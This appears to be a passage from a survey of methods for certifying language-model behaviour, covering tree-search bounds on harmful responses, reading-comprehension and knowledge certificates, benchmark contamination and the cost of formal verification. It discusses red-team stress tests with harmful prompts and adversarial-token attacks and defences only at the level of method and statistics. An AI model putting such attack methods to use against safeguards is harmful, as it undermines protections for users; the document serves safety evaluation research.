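In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree but calculate only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. They look for harm too rare to appear in a small sample. They average the model's internal representations of 64 harmful responses and of 64 harmless ones, and take the difference as a "harmful" direction. The search then favours partial responses that are probable and close to this direction. The bound is the total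 probability of the harmful responses the search finds, so it remains valid even if the direction is a poor guide.

In one test, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, at temperature 1 and with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response and showed only that the probability of one was below 5.2%. The tree search proved that this probability was at least $4.25 \times 10^{-7}$. If a service received this prompt a billion times, it would therefore produce at least 425 harmful responses on average. With Phi-4 and a similar prompt, the lower bound was about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is too low to be informative.

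The bounds can also be far below the true probability. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one set of samples at temperature 1 gave a lower limit of 2.7% at 95% confidence. The tree search, with the same budget, gave $5.7 \times 10^{-16}$, nearly 50 trillion times lower. The probability of harm is spread across many differently worded responses, and a search of 1,000 tokens can complete only a few responses of up to 128 tokens. When harm is common enough to appear in a sample, sampling gives much tighter bounds.

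Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two searches on 50 prompts per task, using their own implementation of the method by Nazeri and colleagues. They gave both searches the same budget of forward passes for each prompt, but the Nazeri method exceeded it by 10 to 80%.

| Task | Model | BEAVER: risky / safe / open | Nazeri and colleagues: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Qwen3-4B | 19 / 10 / 21 | 12 / 0 / 38 |
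| Secure code | Gemma-3-12B | 18 / 11 / 21 | 13 / 0 / 37 |
| Toxicity | Qwen3-4B | 8 / 22 / 20 | 6 / 0 / 44 |
| Toxicity | Gemma-3-12B | 47 / 0 / 3 | 20 / 0 / 30 |

The harm-only search cannot certify a prompt as safe, because it has no upper bound on harm. But the 10% threshold favours BEAVER, which stops at responses less probable than its tolerance and would probably miss harm that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

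### Short responses and raw probabilities

BEAVER's tests limited responses to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, so a violation that would come later doesn't count. The limit matters little for the coding task, where the insecure line comes next, but it matters more for requests for dangerous advice. Some of the harmful responses that Nazeri and colleagues found begin with several sentences about the seriousness of the crime before giving the advice, so a 32-token limit would have cut them off while they still looked like refusals.

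Raising the limit is difficult because long responses are individually improbable. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a response of 32 tokens has a probability of about 0.0008, which is below the tolerance of 0.001. At 500 tokens, the probability is about $10^{-48}$. The gap between the bounds may therefore be wide even for a model that almost always refuses, because it can phrase the refusal in thousands of ways and the search can't count them all.

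The main results are for temperature 1, but BEAVER can also verify a service's own sampling settings, which usually takes less computation. With Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, top-$p$ 0.8 and top-$k$ 20, open coding prompts fell from 144 to 9 and safe ones rose from 53 to 189, while risky ones barely changed, from 103 to 102. Under greedy decoding, only 85 were risky, so at least 18 of the 103 prompts that were risky at temperature 1 had an acceptable greedy response. The same was true of at least 21 of the 52 risky toxicity prompts.

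BEAVER can't verify a service that returns only text, but a short list of the most probable tokens and their probabilities might be enough. On the coding task, the search kept only about five tokens per expansion on average, and it can add the probability of the remaining tokens to the upper bound.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the chain is usually much too long to search. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and ran BEAVER only on the answers that could follow each chain. The guarantee is certain for a given chain, but conclusions about chains in general are statistical.

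On the toxicity task, chains containing a decision to refuse rarely led to a risky answer distribution: 6 of 103 did for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On the coding task, many more chains contained code that passed the security check but led to risky answers: 11 of 49 for the DeepSeek model and 80 of 164 for Qwen. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code in the chain stopped before the insecure line, and the answer then added it. The drafts had passed because they were incomplete, so someone who checked only the chain would have missed the risk. The result doesn't show that the models switched from a secure solution to an insecure one.

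## Certificates of what a model can read and know

Most certificates so far concern failures, such as harmful answers, leaked data or a label that changes when a synonym replaces a word. Sampling prompts from a distribution can also show how often a model answers factual questions correctly. A correct answer may come from a text in the prompt or from knowledge stored in the model's weights during training. The difference matters to users because a chatbot that answers from a hospital's documents has to read them accurately, while one that works without documents relies on knowledge from training.

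### From a graph to a question

*QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) presents a certificate for questions about supplied texts. The method, later renamed LLMCert-C, starts from a knowledge graph, a network in which labelled links connect people, places and things. In the paper's example, a link labelled "actor" leads from Chandler Bing, a character in the sitcom *Friends*, to Matthew Perry, and another labelled "birth date" leads from Perry to 19 August 1969. The graph, Wikidata5m, has about five million entities, each with the opening of its Wikipedia article and a list of alternative names.

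To make a prompt, a program takes four steps:

1. It starts from a fixed entity, the pivot, and follows links at random to form a path of up to five entities.
2. It writes a question that gives the pivot and the links but hides the rest, such as "Chandler Bing → (actor) → (birth date) → ?", and picks each name at random from the alternatives.
3. It adds the texts about the entities on the path. In harder versions it also shuffles them and adds a distracting text.
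4. It adds two solved examples and a numbered list of possible answers.

To answer, the model has to find out who played Bing and then when that person was born. It must reply with an option number, the answer and a brief reason. The oracle is a short program that checks for the words "correct answer" followed by the right number and ignores the reason.

One specification covers all questions that start from a given pivot. Chaudhary and colleagues estimated that each of their 50 pivots has between 1.4 trillion and 15 quadrillion possible questions, even with paths of at most four entities.

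A distractor is an entity that a model could reach by following a wrong link. For the question about Bing, it would be another person whom the graph links to him as "actor". The program accepts only paths whose links lead to a single answer, so the distractor cannot lead to another answer. It could be an actor with no birth date in the graph, for example.

The wrong turn must also come before the last link, because a wrong turn at the last link would lead to another correct answer. Questions with only one link therefore never have a distractor. If paths of one to four links are equally common, about a quarter of the prompts in the distractor setting have no distractor, and the average results understate how much distractors affect the rest. For GPT-4o, distractors hurt performance most on questions with two links.

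### Nine kinds of medical question

The medical specifications use PrimeKG, a graph that covers about 17,000 diseases and the drugs, genes and symptoms related to them. Each specification fixes a pattern of links instead of a pivot. One of the nine patterns is for questions about which drug treats one of a patient's diseases but is unsafe because of another. The program fills the pattern with random diseases and drugs, and picks one of at least five wordings.

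Suppose the prompt states that propranolol and amlodipine are both indicated for high blood pressure, and that propranolol is contraindicated in asthma. The answer to "Which blood pressure drug should a patient with asthma avoid?" is then propranolol. Amlodipine is the distractor because it meets only one of the two conditions.

PrimeKG contains no descriptive text, so the program uses a template to write a sentence for each link. The model reads a list of these uniform statements, and the results don't carry over to clinical notes or journal articles.

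### Bounds for models from 2024

Each certificate uses 250 prompts and a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, and takes 10 to 20 minutes. The first version of the method, from February 2024, kept drawing prompts until the interval was narrower than ten percentage points or it had drawn 500. The standard interval assumes that the number of draws is fixed in advance, so the stated confidence did not strictly hold. The later design corrects this by fixing the number of prompts.

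The table shows the average bounds on the rate of correct answers for Wikidata5m, from the October 2024 version of the paper.

| Model | Plain | Shuffled | Shuffled, with a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.72–0.83 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.64–0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70–0.81 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.46–0.58 | 0.45–0.57 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 0.35–0.47 | 0.35–0.48 | 0.33–0.45 |
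| Mistral-7B | 0.33–0.45 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.33–0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31–0.43 | 0.31–0.44 | 0.30–0.42 |

Shuffling made almost no difference. Distractors lowered the two strongest models' results by seven or eight points but had very little effect on the small models, perhaps because the small models already got most of the questions wrong.

In the April 2025 version, GPT-4o's bounds are 0.80–0.89 for plain prompts and still 0.62–0.74 for prompts with distractors, so the drop is about twice as large as in October. But in this version the program removes other sentences about the same kinds of link from the plain prompts and leaves them in the distractor prompts. It also adds the distractor to the list of possible answers. GPT-4o clearly does worse on the harder distribution, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the distracting text from that of the other changes.

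All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the bounds are not a guide to current models. Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote the medical specification as a Lumos program in December 2025 and referred readers to the earlier paper for the results.

### What the averages can show

Each pair of bounds in the table is an average over 50 certificates, and up to two or three of these can be expected to miss the true rate for their pivot. As in the bias study, the averaged bounds are wider than necessary for the average rate. The 12,500 prompts behind each entry are enough to estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

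Certified bounds can overlap even when two models probably differ in accuracy. Chaudhary and colleagues tested quantized models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory. With plain prompts, Llama-3-8B's average bounds were 0.31–0.43 at 16 bits and 0.27–0.39 at 4 bits. Because these intervals overlap, they don't establish that quantization did any harm. But accuracy was 36% at 16 bits and 33% at 4 bits, measured on 12,500 prompts each, and a three-point gap on that many prompts is unlikely to be chance. At 8 bits, accuracy was still 36%.

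On PrimeKG, too, some intervals with and without distractors overlap, so those certificates don't establish the general weakness that the paper's summary describes. Pooling the prompts might settle some of these cases, since nine specifications with 250 prompts each would together give an average to within about three points.

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) write in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, the version published at the AISTATS conference, that their results establish "the first formal performance hierarchies among these models". The October 2024 bounds support only a coarse ranking. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are far ahead of the small models, but the intervals for those two overlap almost completely. The models also don't always receive the same prompts, because the program shortens the texts to fit each model's context window. A model with a small window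 may therefore have less irrelevant text to search.

The paper also compares the certificates with a fixed test set. The models scored higher on the fixed set, but its prompts were easier, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed test sets inflate results. A fixed set drawn at random from the certified distribution would, on average, give the same score as the sample used for the certificate.

### The effect of the answer format

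Multiple choice makes scoring reliable but allows guessing. The solved examples in the prompt have five options. If the real questions do too, and a model finds the answer to a share $s$ of them and guesses at random on the rest, its success rate is

$$p = s + \frac{1-s}{5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{5p-1}{4}$$

With distractors, GPT-4o's average accuracy of 68% corresponds to $s = 60\%$, and Llama-3-8B's 36% to only 20%.

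Models can also do better than random guessing by eliminating options. On Wikidata5m, the wrong options include other entities on the path and their neighbours. For the question about Bing's actor, the options could be several people and a single date, and a model could choose correctly from the words "birth date" alone. On PrimeKG, the program makes all the options the same type where possible, such as drugs, which removes most of this advantage.

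The prompt probably also lowers the scores by making the model state its answer before its reason, so it can't work through the links first. When Chaudhary and colleagues asked the 3-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 to reason step by step before answering, its average bounds rose from 0.34–0.46 to 0.45–0.57. They didn't do this for every model because step-by-step reasoning produced five to eight times as many tokens.

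One of the two solved examples for PrimeKG also contains a mistake, at least as the paper prints it. The correct answer, "entity A", is option 4, but the example gives it as "2. entity A". Since the oracle checks only the number, a model that copied this mistake would be marked wrong even if it named the right drug.

The February 2024 version shows how much these choices matter. In that version, models wrote free-form answers and Mistral-7B judged whether they were correct. Mistral-7B's average bounds were 0.47–0.57. The October version used the same model and graph but asked multiple-choice questions. Its average bounds for plain prompts were 0.33–0.45, although guessing should have raised the score. The intervals don't overlap, but they describe different specifications.

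### Reading or remembering

The certificate counts correct answers whether the model read them in the prompt or remembered them from training. Matthew Perry's date of birth appears on thousands of web pages, so a model may have memorised it. A model that learned during training that propranolol can be dangerous in asthma doesn't need to read it in the prompt. Most of the texts supplied for Wikidata5m come from Wikipedia, a standard source of training data.

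The model may sometimes have to answer from memory, because the supplied text may not contain the answer. The program keeps a link between two entities only if a sentence in one of their texts mentions the other, and it assumes that this sentence supports the link. But a sentence can mention two people without stating how they are related.

The 2026 title replaces "knowledge comprehension" with "reading comprehension", which the abstract describes as extracting information from the prompt and reasoning over it. The new name describes the task better, since the prompts are designed to contain everything the model needs. But it still overstates what the oracle measures, because the oracle also accepts answers the model remembered.

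A simple control would be to ask the same questions without the texts. If a model answers 70% correctly with the texts and 45% without them, it needed the texts for at least 25% of the questions. It may have read, remembered or guessed the answers to the other 45% that it got right.

A stricter control would change the facts in the supplied text. If the text moved Perry's birthday from 19 to 20 August, and both dates were among the options, a model that followed the text would choose the 20th, and one that relied on memory would choose the 19th. Replacing all the names with invented ones would also prevent recall, and the solved examples already do this with labels such as "entity A". The program that generates the prompts could make either change, and the same interval would apply to the result.

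### A score for stored knowledge

Measuring what a model remembers requires prompts without supporting texts. In *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this with a score called the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR). They wanted a measure that didn't depend on one wording. Alpaca-7B, for example, correctly gave William Shakespeare's job as "playwright" when the prompt used his name, but answered "boatman" when it used his nickname, "Swan of Avon".

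They describe a fact as a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an object $o$, here Shakespeare, occupation and playwright. Many different prompts can express the subject and relation, and the model may also name the object in several ways, such as "playwright" or "dramatist". $P(o \mid s,r)$ is the average probability, over the different prompts, that the model produces one of these names. KaRR compares it with two baselines:

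$$\text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid r)}}$$

$P(o \mid s)$ is the probability of the object when the prompt mentions Shakespeare but doesn't specify the relation, and $P(o \mid r)$ is its average probability in prompts about the occupations of many different people. Suppose the model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 when asked for Shakespeare's occupation, 0.01 when the prompt doesn't specify the relation, and 0.002 on average across different people. The two ratios are 30 and 150, and KaRR is about 67. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its KaRR is above 22. They chose this threshold so that the share of facts known to GPT2-XL matched human judgements on 200 facts.

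The baselines discount lucky guesses. A model may say that the actor Jean Marais spoke French only because the name sounds French. But it would then also tend to produce "French" in other sentences about Marais, which raises $P(o \mid s)$ and lowers the score.

To test this, Dong and colleagues replaced correct objects with common but wrong ones. KaRR counted 1.9% of these false facts as known to GPT2-XL. Checking whether the wrong object was the model's top answer gave 3.8%, and checking whether it was among the top ten gave 64.3%.

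However, a ratio can be high when the probability is low. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and both baselines are 0.01%, KaRR is 100 and the fact counts as known. The opposite error can occur with common answers. If a model is certain that a person's native language is English, but the baselines are 30% across other people and 2% without the relation, KaRR is only about 13 and the fact counts as unknown.

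The averaging also hides the inconsistency that KaRR was meant to detect. A model that always gives the answer for half of the wordings and never for the other half gets the same score as one that gives it half the time for every wording.

### What KaRR found

Dong and colleagues scored 20 models on 10,691 facts covering 600 relations. OPT, the largest with 175 billion parameters, came first but knew only 23.1% of the facts by this measure. The results for LLaMA and two models fine-tuned from it are harder to interpret:

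| Model | Share of facts counted as known |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 13.9% |
| Alpaca-13B | 8.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 14.6% |

They suggest that Vicuna gained knowledge from fine-tuning on data from a more knowledgeable model. But fine-tuning also changes which wording a model is likely to produce, and KaRR depends on the probabilities of particular continuations. Alpaca may have kept most of LLaMA's knowledge but become less likely to complete sentences in the expected form.

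Volunteers wrote about ten prompts for each of 410 facts, and others rated GPT2-XL's answers. The ranking of facts by KaRR had a Kendall correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.32 for averaging the probabilities without baselines. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that KaRR and the human ratings put about 71% of pairs of facts in the same order.

KaRR also identified 95% of the facts that GPT2-XL did not consistently know. This figure alone is limited evidence of KaRR's accuracy, because a test that labelled every fact unknown would score 100%.

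### From a score to a certificate

KaRR is an estimate, not a certificate. Its overall score is a share of facts, so a confidence interval would be easy to add. With 10,691 independent draws, the interval would extend about 1.3 points in each direction. It would apply to the distribution that Dong and colleagues sampled, which has at most 20 facts per relation and so gives rare relations far more weight than ordinary questions do. The problems with the threshold would also affect the interval, and an evaluator could calculate it only for models that reveal their token probabilities.

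Counting correct answers is simpler and works with any model. An evaluator could draw facts at random, with a random wording for each, ask the questions without supporting text, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate. To measure how consistent the model's knowledge is, the evaluator would instead have to ask about each fact in several ways and count the fact as a success only if all the answers were correct.

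## How certificates differ from benchmarks and attack tests

A certificate of stored knowledge would look much like an ordinary benchmark score with an error bar. The table shows what each kind of evidence establishes.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How often the model succeeds on the listed items | Any other item |
| Successful attack | At least one failure exists | How common failures are |
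| Worst-case certificate | No failure exists in the perturbation set | Inputs outside the set |
| Statistical certificate | Limits on how often failures occur over a prompt distribution, at a stated confidence | Which prompts fail, and other distributions |

A failed attack shows very little, because a better attack may succeed. Attackers who adapt their search to a particular defence have recently broken many defences supported only by benchmark results.

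### Enclosing the true robustness

Attacks and worst-case certificates are more informative together. Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier labels 60 of 100 test texts correctly under every permitted change. The best available attack produces a wrong label for 15 others, including any that the classifier mislabels without an attack. The remaining 25 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 85%:

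$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A tighter verifier raises the lower limit on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack reduces the upper limit. The two limits can be combined only if both tests use the same model, texts and perturbation set. For example, the 20-token attacks by Chen and colleagues can't be combined with their certificates, which cover about two substitutions.

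Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide real figures of this kind for their small character-level classifiers. They compared their Lipschitz certificates with an attack called Charmer and, for single edits, with a check of every altered version. These are the percentages of texts that stayed correct:

| Dataset | Edits | Certified | Exact | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 1 | 38.80 | 62.07 | 62.20 |
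| AG-News | 2 | 13.93 | unknown | 46.47 |
| Fake-News | 1 | 91.33 | 92.00 | 92.00 |
| Fake-News | 2 | 75.33 | unknown | 79.33 |

For one edit, the attack came within 0.2 points of the exact figure on all four datasets. Nearly all of the gap on AG-News therefore came from the certificate. The same may be true for two edits, but these can alter a text in billions of ways, so the attack could more easily miss a failure.

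These limits apply only to the texts in the test. The AG-News figures come from 1,000 stories. If those are a random sample, the two-edit range of 14 to 46% widens to about 12 to 50% for news stories in general. Certified accuracy depends on the test sample, as a benchmark score does, even though each certified item has a proof.

### A benchmark as a random sample

In their work on bias, Chaudhary and colleagues present certification as an alternative to benchmarking. They argue that benchmarks contain a limited number of cases, that models may have trained on the test questions, and that a score does not guarantee how a model will behave on other inputs.

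The limited number of cases is a weak objection, since their own certificates use 50 draws each. How the evaluator chose the cases matters more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. If that assumption holds, a benchmark supports the same Clopper-Pearson interval as a certificate. For example, a model that answers 870 of 1,000 randomly drawn questions correctly has a success rate of about 85 to 89% over the population, at 95% confidence.

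Benchmark developers rarely choose questions at random from a defined range of tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% selected any of their items this way. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For most benchmarks without such random sampling, an error bar describes an unspecified population. A certificate has to specify the population, because a program needs a rule for drawing prompts from it.

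*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the two quantities that a benchmark score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy of 87% is exact, but its generalized accuracy still has the interval of 85 to 89%. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*. A statistical certificate is always a claim about generalized accuracy.

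One advantage of fixed questions is that every model answers the same ones. Miller points out that some questions are hard for most models, so comparing two models question by question removes part of the random variation. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference between their scores if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator can get the same benefit from a certificate by giving both models the same random prompts.

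### Error bars on small test sets

The usual error bar for a success rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 20 questions in a small test correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas Clopper-Pearson gives a lower limit of 83%.

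Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximate method from 1927, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. For certificates, the extra width has a purpose. The table shows how often each 95% interval contains the true rate in the earlier example of a model with a true success rate of 99% and a test with 50 draws.

| Interval | Contains 99% |
|---|---|
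| Normal approximation | 39.5% |
| Wilson | 91.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% |

The normal approximation does so badly because 60.5% of such tests end with 50 successes out of 50, and the interval then has no width. Wilson does much better but still falls short of 95%. This is compatible with the results of Bowyer and colleagues, who averaged over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so Wilson's errors in the two directions largely cancelled. Safety tests usually concern rates close to 0 or 100%, and a certificate's confidence level must hold whatever the true rate is, so a certificate needs an interval whose coverage never falls below that level.

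### Questions from the same source

All these intervals assume independent questions, but many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage or several variants of one problem. A model that misinterprets a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller treated each passage in DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, as a cluster, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

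*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how reusing templates affects the variability of scores on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of a small mathematics model's score was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points. The usual error bar stayed about the same width, so the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

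A standard formula from survey research explains most of the increase. If $V$ problems come from each template and the correlation between results on the same template is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (V-1)\rho$$

Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74. With ten variants per template the factor is 7.66, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones.

Certificates avoid this problem when the program draws each prompt independently, but the guarantee then covers only prompts the program can produce. A program with ten templates can give a valid certificate for prompts from those templates. Reading that certificate as a statement about school mathematics in general is the same mistake as ignoring the clustering in a benchmark.

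### Test questions in the training data

A confidence interval also assumes that the questions were drawn independently of the model. This assumption fails if the developer trained the model on leaked questions, because success on them no longer indicates how the model would do on the rest of the population.

Evidence of leakage has become much more direct. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, with scores on newly written questions. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some models, but hardly at all for the leading ones. By February 2026, the leading models were affected too, at least in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact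 details of the task description for some of the 500 tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. After answering a test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test set, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. In one case it copied the original's misspelling "examble".

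If every leaked item counts as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last among four models. The lower figure probably understates its ability, because it could have solved some of the leaked problems without the leak. On HumanEval its score falls from 100% to 3.66%, which is implausibly low for a model that performs well on other coding tests.

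Fresh prompts largely solve the problem of memorised questions, because a program that can generate trillions of prompts will almost never produce one that appeared word for word in the model's training data. The material inside the prompts may still have been in that data, as with the Wikipedia facts in the reading certificates and the well-known jailbreaks in the bias certificates.

A developer could also train a model on the output of the certifying program. The certificate would still be true, because the model would do well on that distribution, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model performs elsewhere. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has evidence of a similar effect on benchmarks. Small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks lowered the success rate of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes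 may have made some tasks harder, but such large drops suggest that the models had adapted to the original tasks.

Keeping questions secret also keeps them fresh. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). A secret set drawn at random from a stated population would support the same interval as a certificate, although outsiders couldn't inspect the questions.

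Neither remedy corrects a faulty oracle. OpenAI also audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, so a certificate based on those tests would have given the wrong success rate with high confidence.

### Checking an estimate against an exact count

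For very small networks, researchers can compare a sampling method with the exact answer. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) does this for RoMA, a method that estimates the share of altered inputs on which a classifier keeps its label. RoMA draws random altered inputs and records the confidence of the second-placed label for each. It then fits a normal distribution to these values, rescaling them first if necessary, and calculates how often the label would change. Unlike a simple count, the fitted curve can estimate the frequency of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if the curve has the right shape.

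RoMA was compared with Exact Count, a formal method that divides the input region into smaller and smaller pieces until it can prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the sizes of the safe pieces proves exactly what share of the region is safe, whereas most formal verifiers only determine whether any failure exists.

On six small synthetic networks, the results from RoMA and Exact Count differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between four minutes and an hour. On another synthetic network and five networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, so there are no exact figures to compare with RoMA's results.

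The agreement is only limited reassurance for safety-critical systems, which would need far higher shares than the six networks' exact values of 4.65% to 89.40%. At 99%, an error of one percentage point could double the estimated failure rate or reduce it to zero, while the same error matters little at 50%. RoMA underestimated the failure rate of the most robust of the six networks, giving 9.64% when the true rate was 10.60%.

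None of these networks was a language model. Levy and colleagues also applied RoMA to two BERT sentiment classifiers, replacing words with similar ones, and estimated that the classifiers still labelled 97.18% and 96.60% of the altered sentences correctly. The confidence values didn't follow a normal distribution for 18% of the sentences with one classifier and 25% with the other.

For typing errors, the data didn't fit a normal distribution even after rescaling. There were few enough single-letter replacements to check them all, which gave an exact robustness of 94.61% for one classifier and 93.84% for the other. Sampling 500 altered versions of each of 500 sentences gave 94.44% and 93.94%. This is good evidence that random sampling works on a real language model, but it doesn't support using the normal distribution. A simple count with a Clopper-Pearson interval would have needed no assumption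 about the shape of the distribution.

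## Computational cost, hardness and numerical error

The methods in the earlier sections require widely different amounts of computation, measured in different units. In the table, $n$ is the prompt length, $d$ is the number of tokens an attacker may add, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance of a tree search.

| Method | Unit of cost | Longer prompt | Longer response | Larger perturbation | Access |
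|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Passes through the network | No more passes | Labels only | Same cost, looser bounds | Weights |
| Linear bounds | Numbers to bound | Up to $n^2$ attention scores | Labels only | Same cost, looser bounds | Weights |
| Exact verification | Cases to split | Exponential at worst | Labels only | More cases | Weights |
| Boxes around embeddings | Encoder runs | No more runs | Labels only | More texts to run | Embeddings, last layers |
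| Erase-and-check | Filter calls | None for suffixes, about $n^d/d!$ for scattered tokens | No effect | $d+1$ for suffixes, steep for scattered tokens | Text |
| VALID | Responses drawn | No more draws | One pass per token | Covers every prompt | Token probabilities |
| Masking and voting | Altered copies | No more copies if the visible share is fixed | One pass per token and copy | More copies, up to a limit | Text |
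| Prompt sampling | Prompts drawn | No more draws | One pass per token | No more draws | Text |
| Tree search | Forward passes | No more passes | Up to $1/\varepsilon$ per token | One prompt only | Token probabilities |

A longer prompt also makes each pass slower, whatever the method.

Take a prompt of 100 tokens in which an attacker may change or add up to three, and a response of up to 32 tokens. With five substitutes per token, there are 20,336,751 versions with at most three substitutions. These are rough costs for the same prompt:

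| Method | Estimated cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 to 4 forward passes | |
| Linear bounds | 307,200 ReLU inputs, plus 10,000 attention scores per head and layer | Six layers with 512 ReLUs per token |
| Exact verification | Up to $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ cases | 100 ReLUs that may be on or off |
| Boxes around embeddings | 100 encoder runs and a short proof | 100 altered versions |
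| Erase-and-check | 4 filter calls for a suffix, 298 for one block, 166,751 for scattered tokens | |
| VALID | Up to 160 forward passes | Five draws |
| Masking and voting | 1,000 classifier runs | 10 tokens visible, 80% of copies agree |
| Prompt sampling | 8,000 forward passes | 250 prompts |
| Tree search | Fewer than 32,000 forward passes | Tolerance of 0.001 |

Interval bounds require the least computation, but they would almost certainly prove nothing about a large model with ordinary training. The 8,000 passes for prompt sampling give only an average over a distribution. Making 166,751 filter calls guarantees that the system rejects a harmful prompt wherever the attacker inserts three tokens.

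Proofs, prompt sampling and tree search happen once, before deployment, but erase-and-check, VALID and voting must run again for every user prompt. If each prompt requires classifying 1,000 copies, a service that receives a million prompts a day would need a billion classifier runs daily.

### Why exact verification can take so long

Exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case because the problem itself is hard. A verifier must decide whether any permitted input to a ReLU network leads to a forbidden output, and *Reluplex* argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would lead to one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that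 no such method exists.

The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The network uses 1 for true, 0 for false and $1-x$ for "not $x$". It computes "or" as

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. Adding up the results shows whether every condition holds. Further ReLUs rule out fractions, because for $x$ between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(0.1-x) + \text{ReLU}(x-0.9)$ equals 0.1 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle quickly.

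Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. The 2017 argument that the problem is in NP relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, but set no limit on how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off. This makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a suitable input, or rule one out, in polynomial time. With $k$ ReLUs there are up to $2^k$ combinations to try, so the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, not the size of the linear layers. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

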